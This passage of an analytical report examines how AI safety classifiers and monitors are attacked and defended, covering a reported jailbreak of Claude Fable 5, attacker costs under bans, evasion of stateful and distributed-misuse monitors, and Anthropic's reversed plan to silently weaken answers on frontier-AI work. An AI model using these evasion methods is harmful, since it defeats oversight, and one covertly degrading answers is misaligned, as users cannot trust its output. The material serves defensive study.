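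The comparison is persuasive within its limits, though Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome. It shows that these answers were available elsewhere, but not how far someone could have pushed the technique on a harder target. The classifiers also missed exploit code, although the rules Anthropic published in July place writing exploits in the high-risk category, which the classifiers should block, and say that Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By those rules, the classifiers missed something more serious than a routine task, even if the result did no harm.

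Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail a cyberattacker would need. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. After that, programmers got more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

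AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes the jailbreak as "now addressed". That is fair for the technique Amazon reported, but the 99% figure doesn't cover adaptive attacks, which broke many defences for image classifiers.

The repair may have changed little for someone who wanted the same help, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same code. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor, blocking it mainly restored the government's confidence.

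### Secrecy or repair?

Keeping the classifiers' weights and scores private did not prevent the Fable 5 bypass, because Amazon's researchers needed neither. Secrecy probably slowed their work, as it slowed attackers in the experiments on image classifiers.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports the clearest test of secrecy without other controls. An automated search that received only "flagged" or "not flagged" in response to its queries got past Anthropic's deployed classifier with 660,000 queries and OpenAI's with 800,000, using accounts exempt from bans. Hiding a classifier's weights can therefore force an attacker to make many attempts that the company can see, but this protects the model only if the company acts on them.

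Anthropic's ability to repair its safeguards did more to bring Fable 5 back. The company could withdraw the model within hours, train a new classifier in under three weeks and deploy it to all users at once. It didn't have to retrain Fable 5 because the classifier is a separate, much smaller model.

Fast repair also makes attackers pay for new searches more often. FAR.AI estimated that a search costs at least $14,000 for the two strongest models. At that price, a repair after every 100 uses would add $140 to the cost of each use.

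However, an expert may work much faster than the company. Suppose each search takes six hours, as AISI's did for GPT-5.5, and the company needs a day to notice and repair each jailbreak. An attacker who starts a new search after every repair would have a working jailbreak for 24 hours out of every 30, or 80% of the time. If repairs took 18 days, as with Fable 5, the share would be almost 99%. Repairs therefore protect a model well only if they also make the next search harder, or if the company can stop the attacker from searching.

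Anthropic also has to find out that a jailbreak exists. Amazon's researchers reported theirs, which gave Anthropic a description of the technique to train against. A criminal would have kept it secret, and Anthropic would have had to discover it by monitoring how people used the model.

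## Which protections survive attackers who can only send queries?

Some protections keep working after attackers learn how they work. To identify them, suppose an attacker knows a system's whole design but not its weights, and can learn more only by sending queries. This is Kerckhoffs's assumption, with the weights as the key. Safeguards that remove errors or hazardous knowledge from a model, such as adversarial training, certified defences and data filtering, don't depend on secrecy, so they work just as well when the attacker knows the design. Bans, monitoring, randomness and identity checks leave the errors in place and are meant to make them harder to find or use.

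### Bans and the price of an account

A photograph that a social network accepts costs the sender almost nothing, but one that it blocks as indecent may cost the sender an account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed measuring attacks with this difference in mind. If every query costs c₀, and a query that the classifier flags costs a further c_f, the attack costs

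Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_f.

Earlier researchers had tried to reduce only Q_total. An attacker who sees only a classifier's labels has to cross its decision boundary repeatedly to locate it, so many of the queries get flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues measured five such attacks, and the classifier flagged at least half of the queries in each one, including 84% in the Boundary Attack.

Attackers can find a classifier's boundary with fewer flagged queries if they send more harmless ones. Suppose the boundary is at one of 1,000 positions between an allowed picture and a blocked one. Repeatedly halving the range finds it in about ten queries, of which the classifier flags about five. Moving one position at a time from the allowed picture may take 1,000 queries, but the classifier flags only the last.

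By accepting more queries in total, Debenedetti and colleagues cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against a commercial detector of indecent pictures, flagged queries fell from 172 to 79 per picture, while total queries rose from 225 to 311. The detector did not ban anyone, but Meta's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Under a similar rule, an attacker who switched accounts after each restriction would have needed 12 accounts per picture instead of 25.

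The number of accounts an attacker needs depends heavily on how many flags the company allows before banning an account. Suppose an attack on a chatbot's safety classifier takes 500,000 queries, somewhat fewer than UK AISI's automated search needed in February 2026, and the classifier flags half of them. If the company bans an account after 20 flags, the attacker needs 250,000 ÷ 20 = 12,500 accounts. If it bans an account after 1,000 flags, the attacker needs 250.

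Fake accounts can be very cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to get a new account past a text-message check. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan. The check is only part of the cost of an account, and paid access to an AI model also requires a payment method, so the last row of the table uses an invented price of $20.

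| Price per account | Ban after 20 flags (12,500 accounts) | Ban after 1,000 flags (250 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (UK text-message check) | $1,250 | $25 |
| $0.26 (US text-message check) | $3,250 | $65 |
| $4.93 (Japanese text-message check) | $61,625 | $1,233 |
| $20 (invented) | $250,000 | $5,000 |

An organised attacker could manage 12,500 accounts, since one reseller in Anthropic's distillation case ran more than 20,000 at once. But the accounts also have to look unrelated. If 500 of them share a payment card, the company can ban all 500 when it notices the first.

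The stricter limit is more likely to shut out honest users. The technology news site VKTR reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the rate is 5% and each triggered session adds one flag, a customer who starts ten sessions a week would collect 20 flags in about 40 weeks and lose the account without having done anything wrong. The same customer would take about 38 years to reach 1,000 flags. A programmer who works on security might trigger the classifier in half of their sessions and reach 20 flags within a month.

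A wide safety margin makes this worse, because each flag is weaker evidence of bad intent. A company can partly solve the problem by counting flags over a shorter period. If it suspended an account for the rest of the month after 20 flags, the customer with ten sessions a week would typically collect only two or three flags that month. An attacker with 250 accounts could make only 5,000 flagged queries a month and would need 50 months to finish the search. By then the company would probably have replaced the classifier several times.

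Bans mostly raise F, the cost of finding an attack. A finished jailbreak gets past the classifier without a flag, so the people who copy it don't lose accounts unless some other check catches them. Spread over 100,000 uses, the $3,250 cost of the accounts adds about three cents per use. Attacks prepared on a surrogate avoid even that cost, because the target flags nothing during preparation.

### Comparing requests with one another

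A company can also look for signs of an attack in a customer's queries. Attacks that estimate a gradient or follow a boundary send thousands of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that keeps each customer's recent pictures and compares every new one with them. A neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers, so that a slightly rotated or brightened copy gets nearly the same numbers as the original. If a new picture is too close, on average, to the 50 stored pictures most similar to it, the company bans the account.

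The detection threshold was set so that ordinary pictures would trigger it 0.1% of the time. Existing attacks still succeeded, but the Boundary Attack triggered 288 detections for each picture it altered, and the label-only attack that estimates gradients triggered 6,377. The attacker would lose an account with each detection.

Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector with methods designed to make related pictures look unrelated. Their best attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. The same attack triggered only 12 detections when the detector compared raw pixel values instead of using the comparison network. They assumed that the company would keep the network's weights secret, so that attackers could not compute how to fool it. The company could also train a new network to replace it.

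They also estimated the cost of avoiding detection entirely. If the company kept only each customer's last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push old pictures out of the record by sending unrelated queries. That would take about 970,000 queries per altered picture, or roughly $1,500 at Google's prices, compared with about $20 without the detector.

Four years later, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could learn enough from such detectors' rejections and bans to raise their success rates to almost 100% against four of them, including this one.

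A defender could respond by treating more pictures as similar, but that also raises more false alarms about honest customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how often a broad class of these detectors can catch attacks at a given false-alarm rate. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is high for a company that bans customers on the first alarm, since a customer who uploads 1,000 holiday photographs would trigger one on average.

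### Misuse spread across accounts

A company that offers language models also has to catch people who split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. In a case Anthropic reported in 2025, attackers used its programming tool Claude Code against thirty targets, giving it small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, recreated distributed attacks with security exercises. A weaker open-weight model directed several copies of GPT-5.2, none of which received the whole task. The open-weight model solved none of the exercises alone but 37% to 40% with this help. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds.

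The team's own monitor compares conversations from all accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is, and software then groups it with similar earlier requests. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and checks whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic passes with almost no delay because the language model reads few groups.

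The new monitor did moderately better than the ordinary one. With 100 honest conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing 1.47% of honest conversations, or about 400 in a stream with 27,200 of them. At the same rate of wrongful refusals, the ordinary monitor caught 55%. At a more sensitive setting, the new monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and wrongly refused 4.30% of honest conversations, while the ordinary monitor had to wrongly refuse 9.01% to catch as many. A real service probably has far more than 100 honest conversations for each harmful one, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as the honest traffic grew.

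Brown and colleagues tested the monitor under something close to Kerckhoffs's assumption. Over two months, six people with full access to the monitor, including its suspicion scores and groups, made more than 100,000 attempts to beat successive versions. They exposed two weaknesses, which the team used to improve the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tried variants of the same one from different accounts.

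They conclude that the monitor does not solve the problem, since someone who works hard enough to disguise each piece can still complete part of a task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) had similarly found that an earlier monitor, which looked for groups of harmful questions, helped, but that attackers who split up their tasks could still often get past it.

A company can only compare requests it has kept. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 and said in a June 2026 statement that it needed the data to study and repair jailbreaks, although the policy hurt it with customers. An attacker who spread 500,000 queries evenly over ten months would leave about 50,000 in any 30-day period, still a large sample if the company can recognise them as related. Someone who asks three dangerous questions a month leaves much less evidence.

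An attacker's queries are harder to recognise when a reseller mixes them with other people's traffic, as the reseller in the distillation case did. Anthropic has built tools to find coordinated accounts. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, so that a network of accounts discovered by one company is less useful for attacking another.

### Randomness and secret keys

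A classifier that behaves unpredictably is harder to study. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) describe several such designs and class them as security by obscurity. One deliberately gives the correct answer only 80% of the time. Another picks one of several trained classifiers at random for each request. Sethi and colleagues found that random selection still let an attacker learn enough to produce inputs that closely resembled legitimate ones.

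Random choices make a search slower. An attacker who compares the answers to two similar inputs can't easily tell whether a difference comes from the inputs or from chance. They can repeat each query and average the results, but reducing the noise to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries. If the company closes accounts that get too many flags, the attacker also needs more accounts.

The disadvantage is that an attacker who repeats a request can also succeed by luck. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a randomised filter has a 1% chance of letting a particular dangerous request through on each independent try, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

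| Tries with the same request | Random filter fails at least once | Filter with fixed choices has let it through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

The last column describes a filter that misses the same share of dangerous requests on average, 1%, but always gives the same answer to the same request. An attacker gains nothing by resending a blocked request but can try a different wording.

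Lucas and colleagues confirmed this with randomised smoothing, a certified defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. Accuracy fell as the attacker made more tries when the defence drew new noise for each prediction, but stayed the same when it reused the same noise. In a defence that cleans up pictures with a generative model, though, fixing the noise reduced accuracy from 88% to 67% under an attack that used the weights. Alternating among three fixed noise patterns restored it to 88%, so this defence needed some variety but not new noise every time.

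Even without a randomised filter, a chatbot that declines a request once may answer it on a later try (the "nag factor"), because the software usually picks each token partly by chance.

Banning accounts raises the cost of attacks that rarely succeed. At a 1% success rate, an attacker fails 99 times on average before the first success. If the filter flags every failure and the company bans accounts after 20 flags, each dangerous answer uses up about five accounts. Those accounts cost $1.30 in total with the US text-message check, or $100 at the hypothetical price of $20 each. The attacker has to pay this again for every question, so bans raise c, the cost per use, but only until someone finds a wording that works nearly every time.

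A company could instead use a secret number as a key to fix the random choices. The same request would then always get the same answer, but someone who knew the design and not the key couldn't predict that answer. If the company had trained the filter to work with many keys, it could change the key in seconds without retraining.

An attacker only needs to find a request that passes the filter, which doesn't require learning the key. Changing the key helps only against errors that depend on the old key. If a jailbreak works under 30% of possible keys and the company changes keys daily, it will work on about three days in ten. If the jailbreak exploits something the filter has learned wrongly, it may work under 95% of keys, and changing them will achieve little. Each change also gives requests that failed before another chance, so a request that passes under 1% of keys has a 63% chance of passing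 under at least one of the next 100.

### Checking who is asking

A company that checks who its customers are can give some of them wider permissions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Those permissions depend on each customer's credentials, which the company can cancel one at a time.

Permissions can also be limited to particular subjects. VKTR reports that Anthropic planned a programme for biomedical researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the ones against cyberattacks. Someone who stole a biologist's credentials could misuse the model for biology, but would still face the cyber classifiers.

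During the 2026 suspension, the US government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the order on Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but it probably came back first because Anthropic knew exactly who would use it.

Identity checks fail when someone steals, buys or forges an identity, or when an approved customer misuses the model. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language shop that sells TikTok accounts labelled as identity-verified, though the only evidence for the label is the shop's own claim. Stricter rules still seem to make fake accounts more expensive. The University of Cambridge attributes their high price in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules. The Japanese price is about 19 times the American one.

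Programmes for trusted users attract attackers because they offer more than ordinary accounts. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often.

The risk also grows with the number of customers. If each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, a programme with 50 customers has about a 40% chance of at least one loss in a year. With 500 customers, the chance is over 99%. One stolen account might be enough for someone who needs only a few dozen answers, and the company can't take those answers back by cancelling the account once it notices. Trusted accounts therefore need monitoring too.

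### When layers fail together

No single protection is enough, so companies combine several. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably not possible for any company at present. It aimed to make each jailbreak either narrow in scope or very hard to find, and to use monitoring to catch the ones that succeeded.

The benefit of layering filters depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a system has three filters and each misses 10% of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, a dangerous request gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three miss the same requests, two of them add nothing and 10% still get through.

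Most real systems are probably somewhere in between. Suppose 2% of dangerous requests get past every filter for the same reason, such as a subject missing from all the filters' training data, and the filters fail independently on the rest.

| How the three filters fail | Dangerous requests that pass all three |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% |
| Together on 2% of requests, otherwise independently | 2.1% |
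| Always together | 10% |

A small overlap therefore makes the system about twenty times worse than it would be if the filters failed independently. Adding a fourth and fifth filter of the same kind would barely help, because the 2% in the overlap would still get through. Attackers also look for requests in the overlap and reuse them, so a test on ordinary dangerous requests can make the layers look more independent than they are.

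Layered filters also add less protection when an attacker can beat them one at a time. If getting past each of three filters takes 1,000 tries, an attacker who can work on them separately needs 3,000 tries in total. If the attacker learns only whether a request passed all three, and the filters fail independently, it could take a billion.

Protections that rely on different information are more likely to fail independently. A cleverly worded request may fool two classifiers that process the same text, but it won't get anyone past an identity check. Chen and colleagues combined their detector, which can't detect attacks prepared on a surrogate, with a form of adversarial training aimed at those attacks. The training cut the success rate of one transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but raised the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

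Different protections can share a weak point. For example, a trusted customer's account may have looser classifiers and be exempt from automatic bans, so someone who steals the account gets past both protections. To benefit from layering protections, a company has to check which of them a single stolen password or mistaken approval would disable.

The table below compares the protections and assumes the company keeps its weights private, because someone running a stolen copy would face none of them.

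| Protection | Does it need a secret? | Can the company replace the secret? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query limits and bans | No | Not applicable | Attackers buy more accounts, or use a finished attack that raises no flags |
| Detection across queries | Partly, the network that compares requests | Yes, by training another | Attackers disguise related requests or prepare the attack elsewhere |
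| Fresh random choices | Yes, each choice until the system makes it | Yes, with every request | Attackers repeat a request until it passes |
| A secret key in the filter | Yes | Yes, within seconds | A jailbreak works under most keys |
| Identity checks and tiered access | Yes, each customer's credentials | Yes, one customer at a time | Someone steals or forges an identity, or an approved customer misuses the model |
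| Several layers | Depends on the layers | Depends on the layers | One weakness or stolen account defeats several layers |

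## Does it help to hide that a safeguard exists or when it acts?

Bans, monitoring and identity checks can work even against attackers who know about them. A company might gain extra protection by not revealing whether it uses a particular defence, or by not telling users when a safeguard has acted on their request. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that hiding a defence can help, but only slightly. Hiding when a safeguard acts may help more, but it also keeps that information from honest users.

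### Guessing whether a model has a defence

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied transfer attacks in which the attacker can choose an ordinary surrogate model or one defended against adversarial examples. They ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets.

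Attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, attacks prepared on undefended surrogates made undefended targets misclassify 77.41% of pictures on average, 49.20 percentage points more than attacks prepared on the best of three defended surrogates. Defended surrogates did better against defended targets, but by a much smaller margin. Even the least effective one beat the undefended surrogates by 4.61 points (19.43% against 14.82%). On ImageNet the two differences were 25.05 and 1.71 points.

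The surrogate did not need the same defence as the target, and highly robust surrogates worked no better than weak ones. The attacker therefore mainly needs to know whether the target has a defence at all.

Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice of models as a game to find out how much hiding that fact helps. The attacker picks a type of surrogate, the defender picks a type of target, and the attacker's payoff is the share of pictures the target misclassifies. The table gives the payoffs for one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet.

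| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the open version of the game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The defender picks the defended model because it would get 36.41% of pictures wrong, compared with 58.16% for an undefended one.

In the hidden version, both sides choose at the same time. If the defender always used the defended model, the attacker would always use a defended surrogate. But against that surrogate, an undefended target makes slightly fewer errors than a defended one (34.84% versus 36.41%), so the defender gains by using an undefended target occasionally. Let q be the share of the time the defender does this. The target's error rate, in percent, is 30.01 + 28.15q if the attacker uses an undefended surrogate and 36.41 − 1.57q if the attacker uses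 a defended one. The two rates are equal when q is about 21.5%, and the target then gets 36.07% of pictures wrong whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

Secrecy therefore saves the defender 0.34 points, while using a defended model in the open game saves 21.75 points, about 64 times as much. Even the 0.34 points depend on the defence causing more mistakes on ordinary pictures. With a defended surrogate, the attack adds more errors to the undefended target (10.62 points) than to the defended one (8.07), and the undefended target has fewer errors in total only because it starts with fewer.

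Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of the 18 pairings of attack and data set, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy did not help on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet, or nine of the 5,000 test pictures.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, but in their open game the defender must commit to a single type of model. If the defender instead announced that it would choose an undefended model at random for 21.5% of requests, an attacker would still get 36.07% with either surrogate. The defender can publish this policy and needs to hide only the random choice made for each request, which works like a key, so the result is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle.

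The experiment also assumes that the attacker never queries the target before the attack. An attacker who could send a few test pictures would quickly learn whether a fixed target had a defence. Based on the CIFAR-10 averages, about eight in ten pictures prepared on an undefended surrogate would fool an undefended model, but only one or two in ten would fool a defended one.

The advice is also hard to apply to chatbots, because a company could hardly leave a fifth of questions about weapons unguarded to keep attackers unsure whether a safeguard is active. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing several defences might work better than mixing defended and undefended models, but they did not test this.

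### What a refusal gives away

Anyone who uses a public chatbot for a while will learn that it has safeguards, because it refuses some requests. The company can still hide whether a refusal came from the input classifier, the model itself or the output classifier. An attacker who knows which layer was responsible can concentrate on it, and beating the layers one at a time takes far fewer tries than getting past them all at once, as in the earlier example of three filters.

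A company can try to hide which layer blocked a request by showing the same refusal message every time, but the timing has to match too. An input classifier can block a request in a fraction of a second, while an output classifier can't act until the model starts writing. To hide the difference, the company would have to hold back every answer until the output classifier had finished, and delay the quick refusals too. If a full answer takes 20 seconds, an honest user who could have started reading after one second would wait 20. If the company instead shows the answer as the model writes it, a reply that stops partway reveals that the output classifier blocked it.

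A safeguard may leave other signs that it exists even when the company does not name it. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports that it could distinguish blocks by separate filters from refusals by the models themselves, with an average score of 98% on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. Giving the same refusal for every block also hides less if the company builds its filter from an open-weight model, because attackers can study their own copy in private.

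Honest developers need much the same information as attackers. A hospital's software, for example, might send a model a patient's question, a list of medicines and some laboratory results. If the refusal names biology as the reason, the developer can check the laboratory results first. If the software gets only "request declined", the developer has to remove one part at a time and try again, which could look to the model's provider like an attacker probing the classifier.

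Companies currently tell users a good deal about when safeguards act. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a blocked API request returns a reason with a category, so that a customer's software can decide what to do next. OpenAI warns users of Codex, its programming tool, when a request needs extra safety checks, so they learn that the request raised concern even if it is then answered.

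For cybersecurity, OpenAI's API gives some customers less immediate feedback. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Requests then return an error code that names the cybersecurity policy. An attacker who gets this error after 50 requests can't easily tell which of them counted against the account. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain can also get the error for a single request, perhaps because the company has less history to examine. A suspension lasts seven days, but anyone who thinks it is a mistake can ask support to lift it early.

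A company could also explain its refusals in detail only to customers whose identity it has checked, and give everyone else the same refusal message. The hospital's developer would then get help that an anonymous attacker would not.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went further than a uniform refusal when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Most of the model's new safeguards notified users when they passed a request to Opus 4.8, but one gave no sign that it had acted. That safeguard was against helping people develop frontier language models, including work such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips.

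Interconnects quotes the original description from the system card, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective. Anthropic could do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran, or using a version with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

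Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might not add comparable safeguards to their own models. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but they would not stop people willing to break them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, adds the national security argument that Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips and close the gap with the United States.

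Weakening a model without an obvious sign was also technically awkward. Anthropic says early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model, though the version it launched did not increase those signs of distress.

Researchers noticed the passage within hours, although the system card was 319 pages long. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes an angry response from open-source developers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Anthropic backed down on 10 June, a day after the release. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 from that week, and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal.

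OpenAI had already faced a milder version of the problem. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum about an earlier model, a user quotes the company as saying it planned to add notices for people whose requests its cybersecurity checks had rerouted.

### Why a hidden safeguard can be narrower

Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could release an invisible one quickly and target it more narrowly, with very few false positives (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

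The argument for hiding when a safeguard acts makes sense, because a visible safeguard lets people test what it catches. Suppose a developer asks Fable 5 for help with a forbidden training system and sees a notice that Opus 4.8 has answered. The developer knows that this wording failed and can try another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls this handing everyone an oracle, meaning a way to check whether the classifier will catch any given request. To compensate, the company has to block a much wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. With a silent safeguard, the developer gets an answer and may not realise that anything is wrong with it.

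In Swire's terms, a silent safeguard is a pit that people can fall into without noticing. But in this kind of work, a developer could often detect the safeguard by running the code, timing it and comparing it with code from another model. A weak result doesn't prove that the safeguard acted, since models also make ordinary mistakes, so the developer would need several comparisons where one notice used to be enough. Silence therefore makes each attempt take more time and work to judge, but the developer still gets feedback.

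A silent safeguard would be harder to detect in subjects where checking an answer takes weeks of lab work, but it would also mislead honest scientists for longer.

### The case against silence

The critics mainly complained that users could no longer rely on the answers. For example, a researcher might ask Fable 5 to write code for two training methods and then compare the results. If the safeguard weakens the code for only one of them, the comparison is wrong and nothing in the output shows it. The researcher might drop a good method or publish a false result. With a visible fallback, they would know to repeat that part of the work with another model.

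Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, concluded he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He called a model that becomes less capable without telling its user "categorically misaligned". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher whom Goldman quotes, feared the limits would affect people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had described a much narrower target, but nobody outside the company could see where the limits applied.

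The 0.03% estimate offered little reassurance to people whose work was close to what the safeguard targeted. It amounts to 300 requests in every million. If nearly all of those came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of the traffic, the share would be about 3%. A researcher at one of them would have good reason to suspect that the safeguard had weakened any disappointing answer.

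Suspicion could also spread well beyond those organisations. Mowshowitz argues that making people worry about 3% of queries does much more harm than openly downgrading 0.3%, even though 0.3% is ten times the 0.03% that the hidden safeguard affected. He points out that many people online insisted the real rate must be higher. They had no practical way to check. Outsiders can count visible blocks, however, and the pseudonymous study *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* set out to do so by putting harmless academic questions to the model.

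Some critics saw the policy as a way to hold back competitors. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while preventing others from doing the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Hiding a safeguard invites this suspicion because outsiders can't see whether the company applies it to dangerous projects or just to rivals.

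Mowshowitz also defends Anthropic on one point, correctly noting that every AI company already suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, often through training. But a user who gets a bland answer about violence can usually tell that the answer is restricted. Someone who asks for working code and gets a deliberately poor version has much less reason to suspect a restriction.

### Who gained time?

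Anthropic's system card disclosed the safeguard, including its subject, likely methods and estimated frequency, but did not say when it acted. This is close to the published random policy in the game, where the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome of each choice. However, the game's payoffs count only the target's errors under attack and leave out honest users who need to know whether they can trust an answer. Those users forced the reversal.

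The disclosure also weakened the safeguard. Anyone building a frontier model now knew to check Fable 5's answers or use another model for that part of the work. Without the disclosure, the safeguard might have stayed secret until a customer noticed a pattern or an employee leaked it. People would probably have been angrier then, because Anthropic would also have had to explain why it had told nobody.

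Anthropic says secrecy helped it release Fable 5 sooner, which benefited the company and customers who wanted the model early. How much sooner is less clear, because Anthropic promised a visible replacement within the same week. Making the replacement precise apparently took longer. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, and it had put robustness and coverage first to launch more quickly, according to the revised system card. The hidden version may therefore have saved Anthropic only a few days of work, while sparing other customers a larger number of false positives.

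There is little evidence that the hidden safeguard delayed the developers it was meant to stop. The hidden version ran for at most a few days, and on 12 June a separate government order over a jailbreak took Fable 5 offline. Building a frontier model takes months, and throughout that week a developer could still get help from Opus 4.8 or another company's model.

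## What does secrecy cost the people who test and rely on safeguards?

Anthropic's customers forced it to show when a safeguard had acted, but no one can judge how good a safeguard is from a visible refusal alone. A hospital choosing a chatbot, or an official deciding whether the public should have it, needs more information. Companies may withhold how a safeguard works, how well it works and how people have broken it, and hiding each does different harm.

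After the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension, publishing the classifier's design would have given an attacker some idea of where to look for weaknesses. Publishing Amazon's exact prompts would have let anyone repeat the attack until Anthropic fixed it, so there was a good reason to keep them private for those weeks. Hiding the share of attacks that the classifier stopped is the hardest to justify, because customers need that figure to compare products, and an attacker can easily find a weak model without it by trying several, as FAR.AI did.

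### What security researchers learned from openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that AI developers should learn from computer security's slow move towards openness. They accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they object that owners come to rely on the secrecy, and that closed systems tend to weaken over time because fewer people find and correct mistakes in them.

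Security engineers write a threat model, which states what kinds of attack a system should withstand and under what conditions. It also states what the system does not protect against, and Hall and colleagues think AI researchers have paid too little attention to this part. A company might state, for example, that its biology classifier should stop one person with 20 accounts and a week to spare, but not a government laboratory. A customer who needed more protection would then know to add it.

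Security researchers also publish attacks. Companies such as AOL and Netflix once released customer data with the names removed, believing this protected customers' privacy. Experts had doubts, but practice changed only after researchers showed that they could identify individuals in the data, and by then nobody could take it back.

Most people can't judge encryption or AI for themselves, and they may have to rely on it if an employer or welfare office uses it. Hall and colleagues argue that openness still helps these people because specialists can check the system on their behalf, as they do for bridges and medicines.

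AI models differ from ordinary software in several ways that weaken the comparison with computer security. Security engineers can usually publish a program without publishing its users' private data, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private or copyrighted. It can also be unclear whom to warn about a flaw. Hall and colleagues ask whether someone who finds a model repeating a person's medical record should tell the model's developer, the owner of the data or the person it describes. They also mention a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, because flaws in both are hard to fix.

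Another difference concerns the measures developers use to train and judge a model. Once people know a measure, they can aim for a good score instead of good behaviour. If a company published 1,000 test questions for a safety classifier, a developer could train on them and score 100% while the classifier still missed many dangerous requests. Hall and colleagues nevertheless think openness about measures has important benefits. An examiner could get most of those benefits by publishing the subjects, the marking rules and the results, and keeping secret only the current questions, which, like a key, are easy to replace.

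Their case rests on the experience of one field, and they don't measure how much safer openness made that field. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it for flaws and developers fix them.

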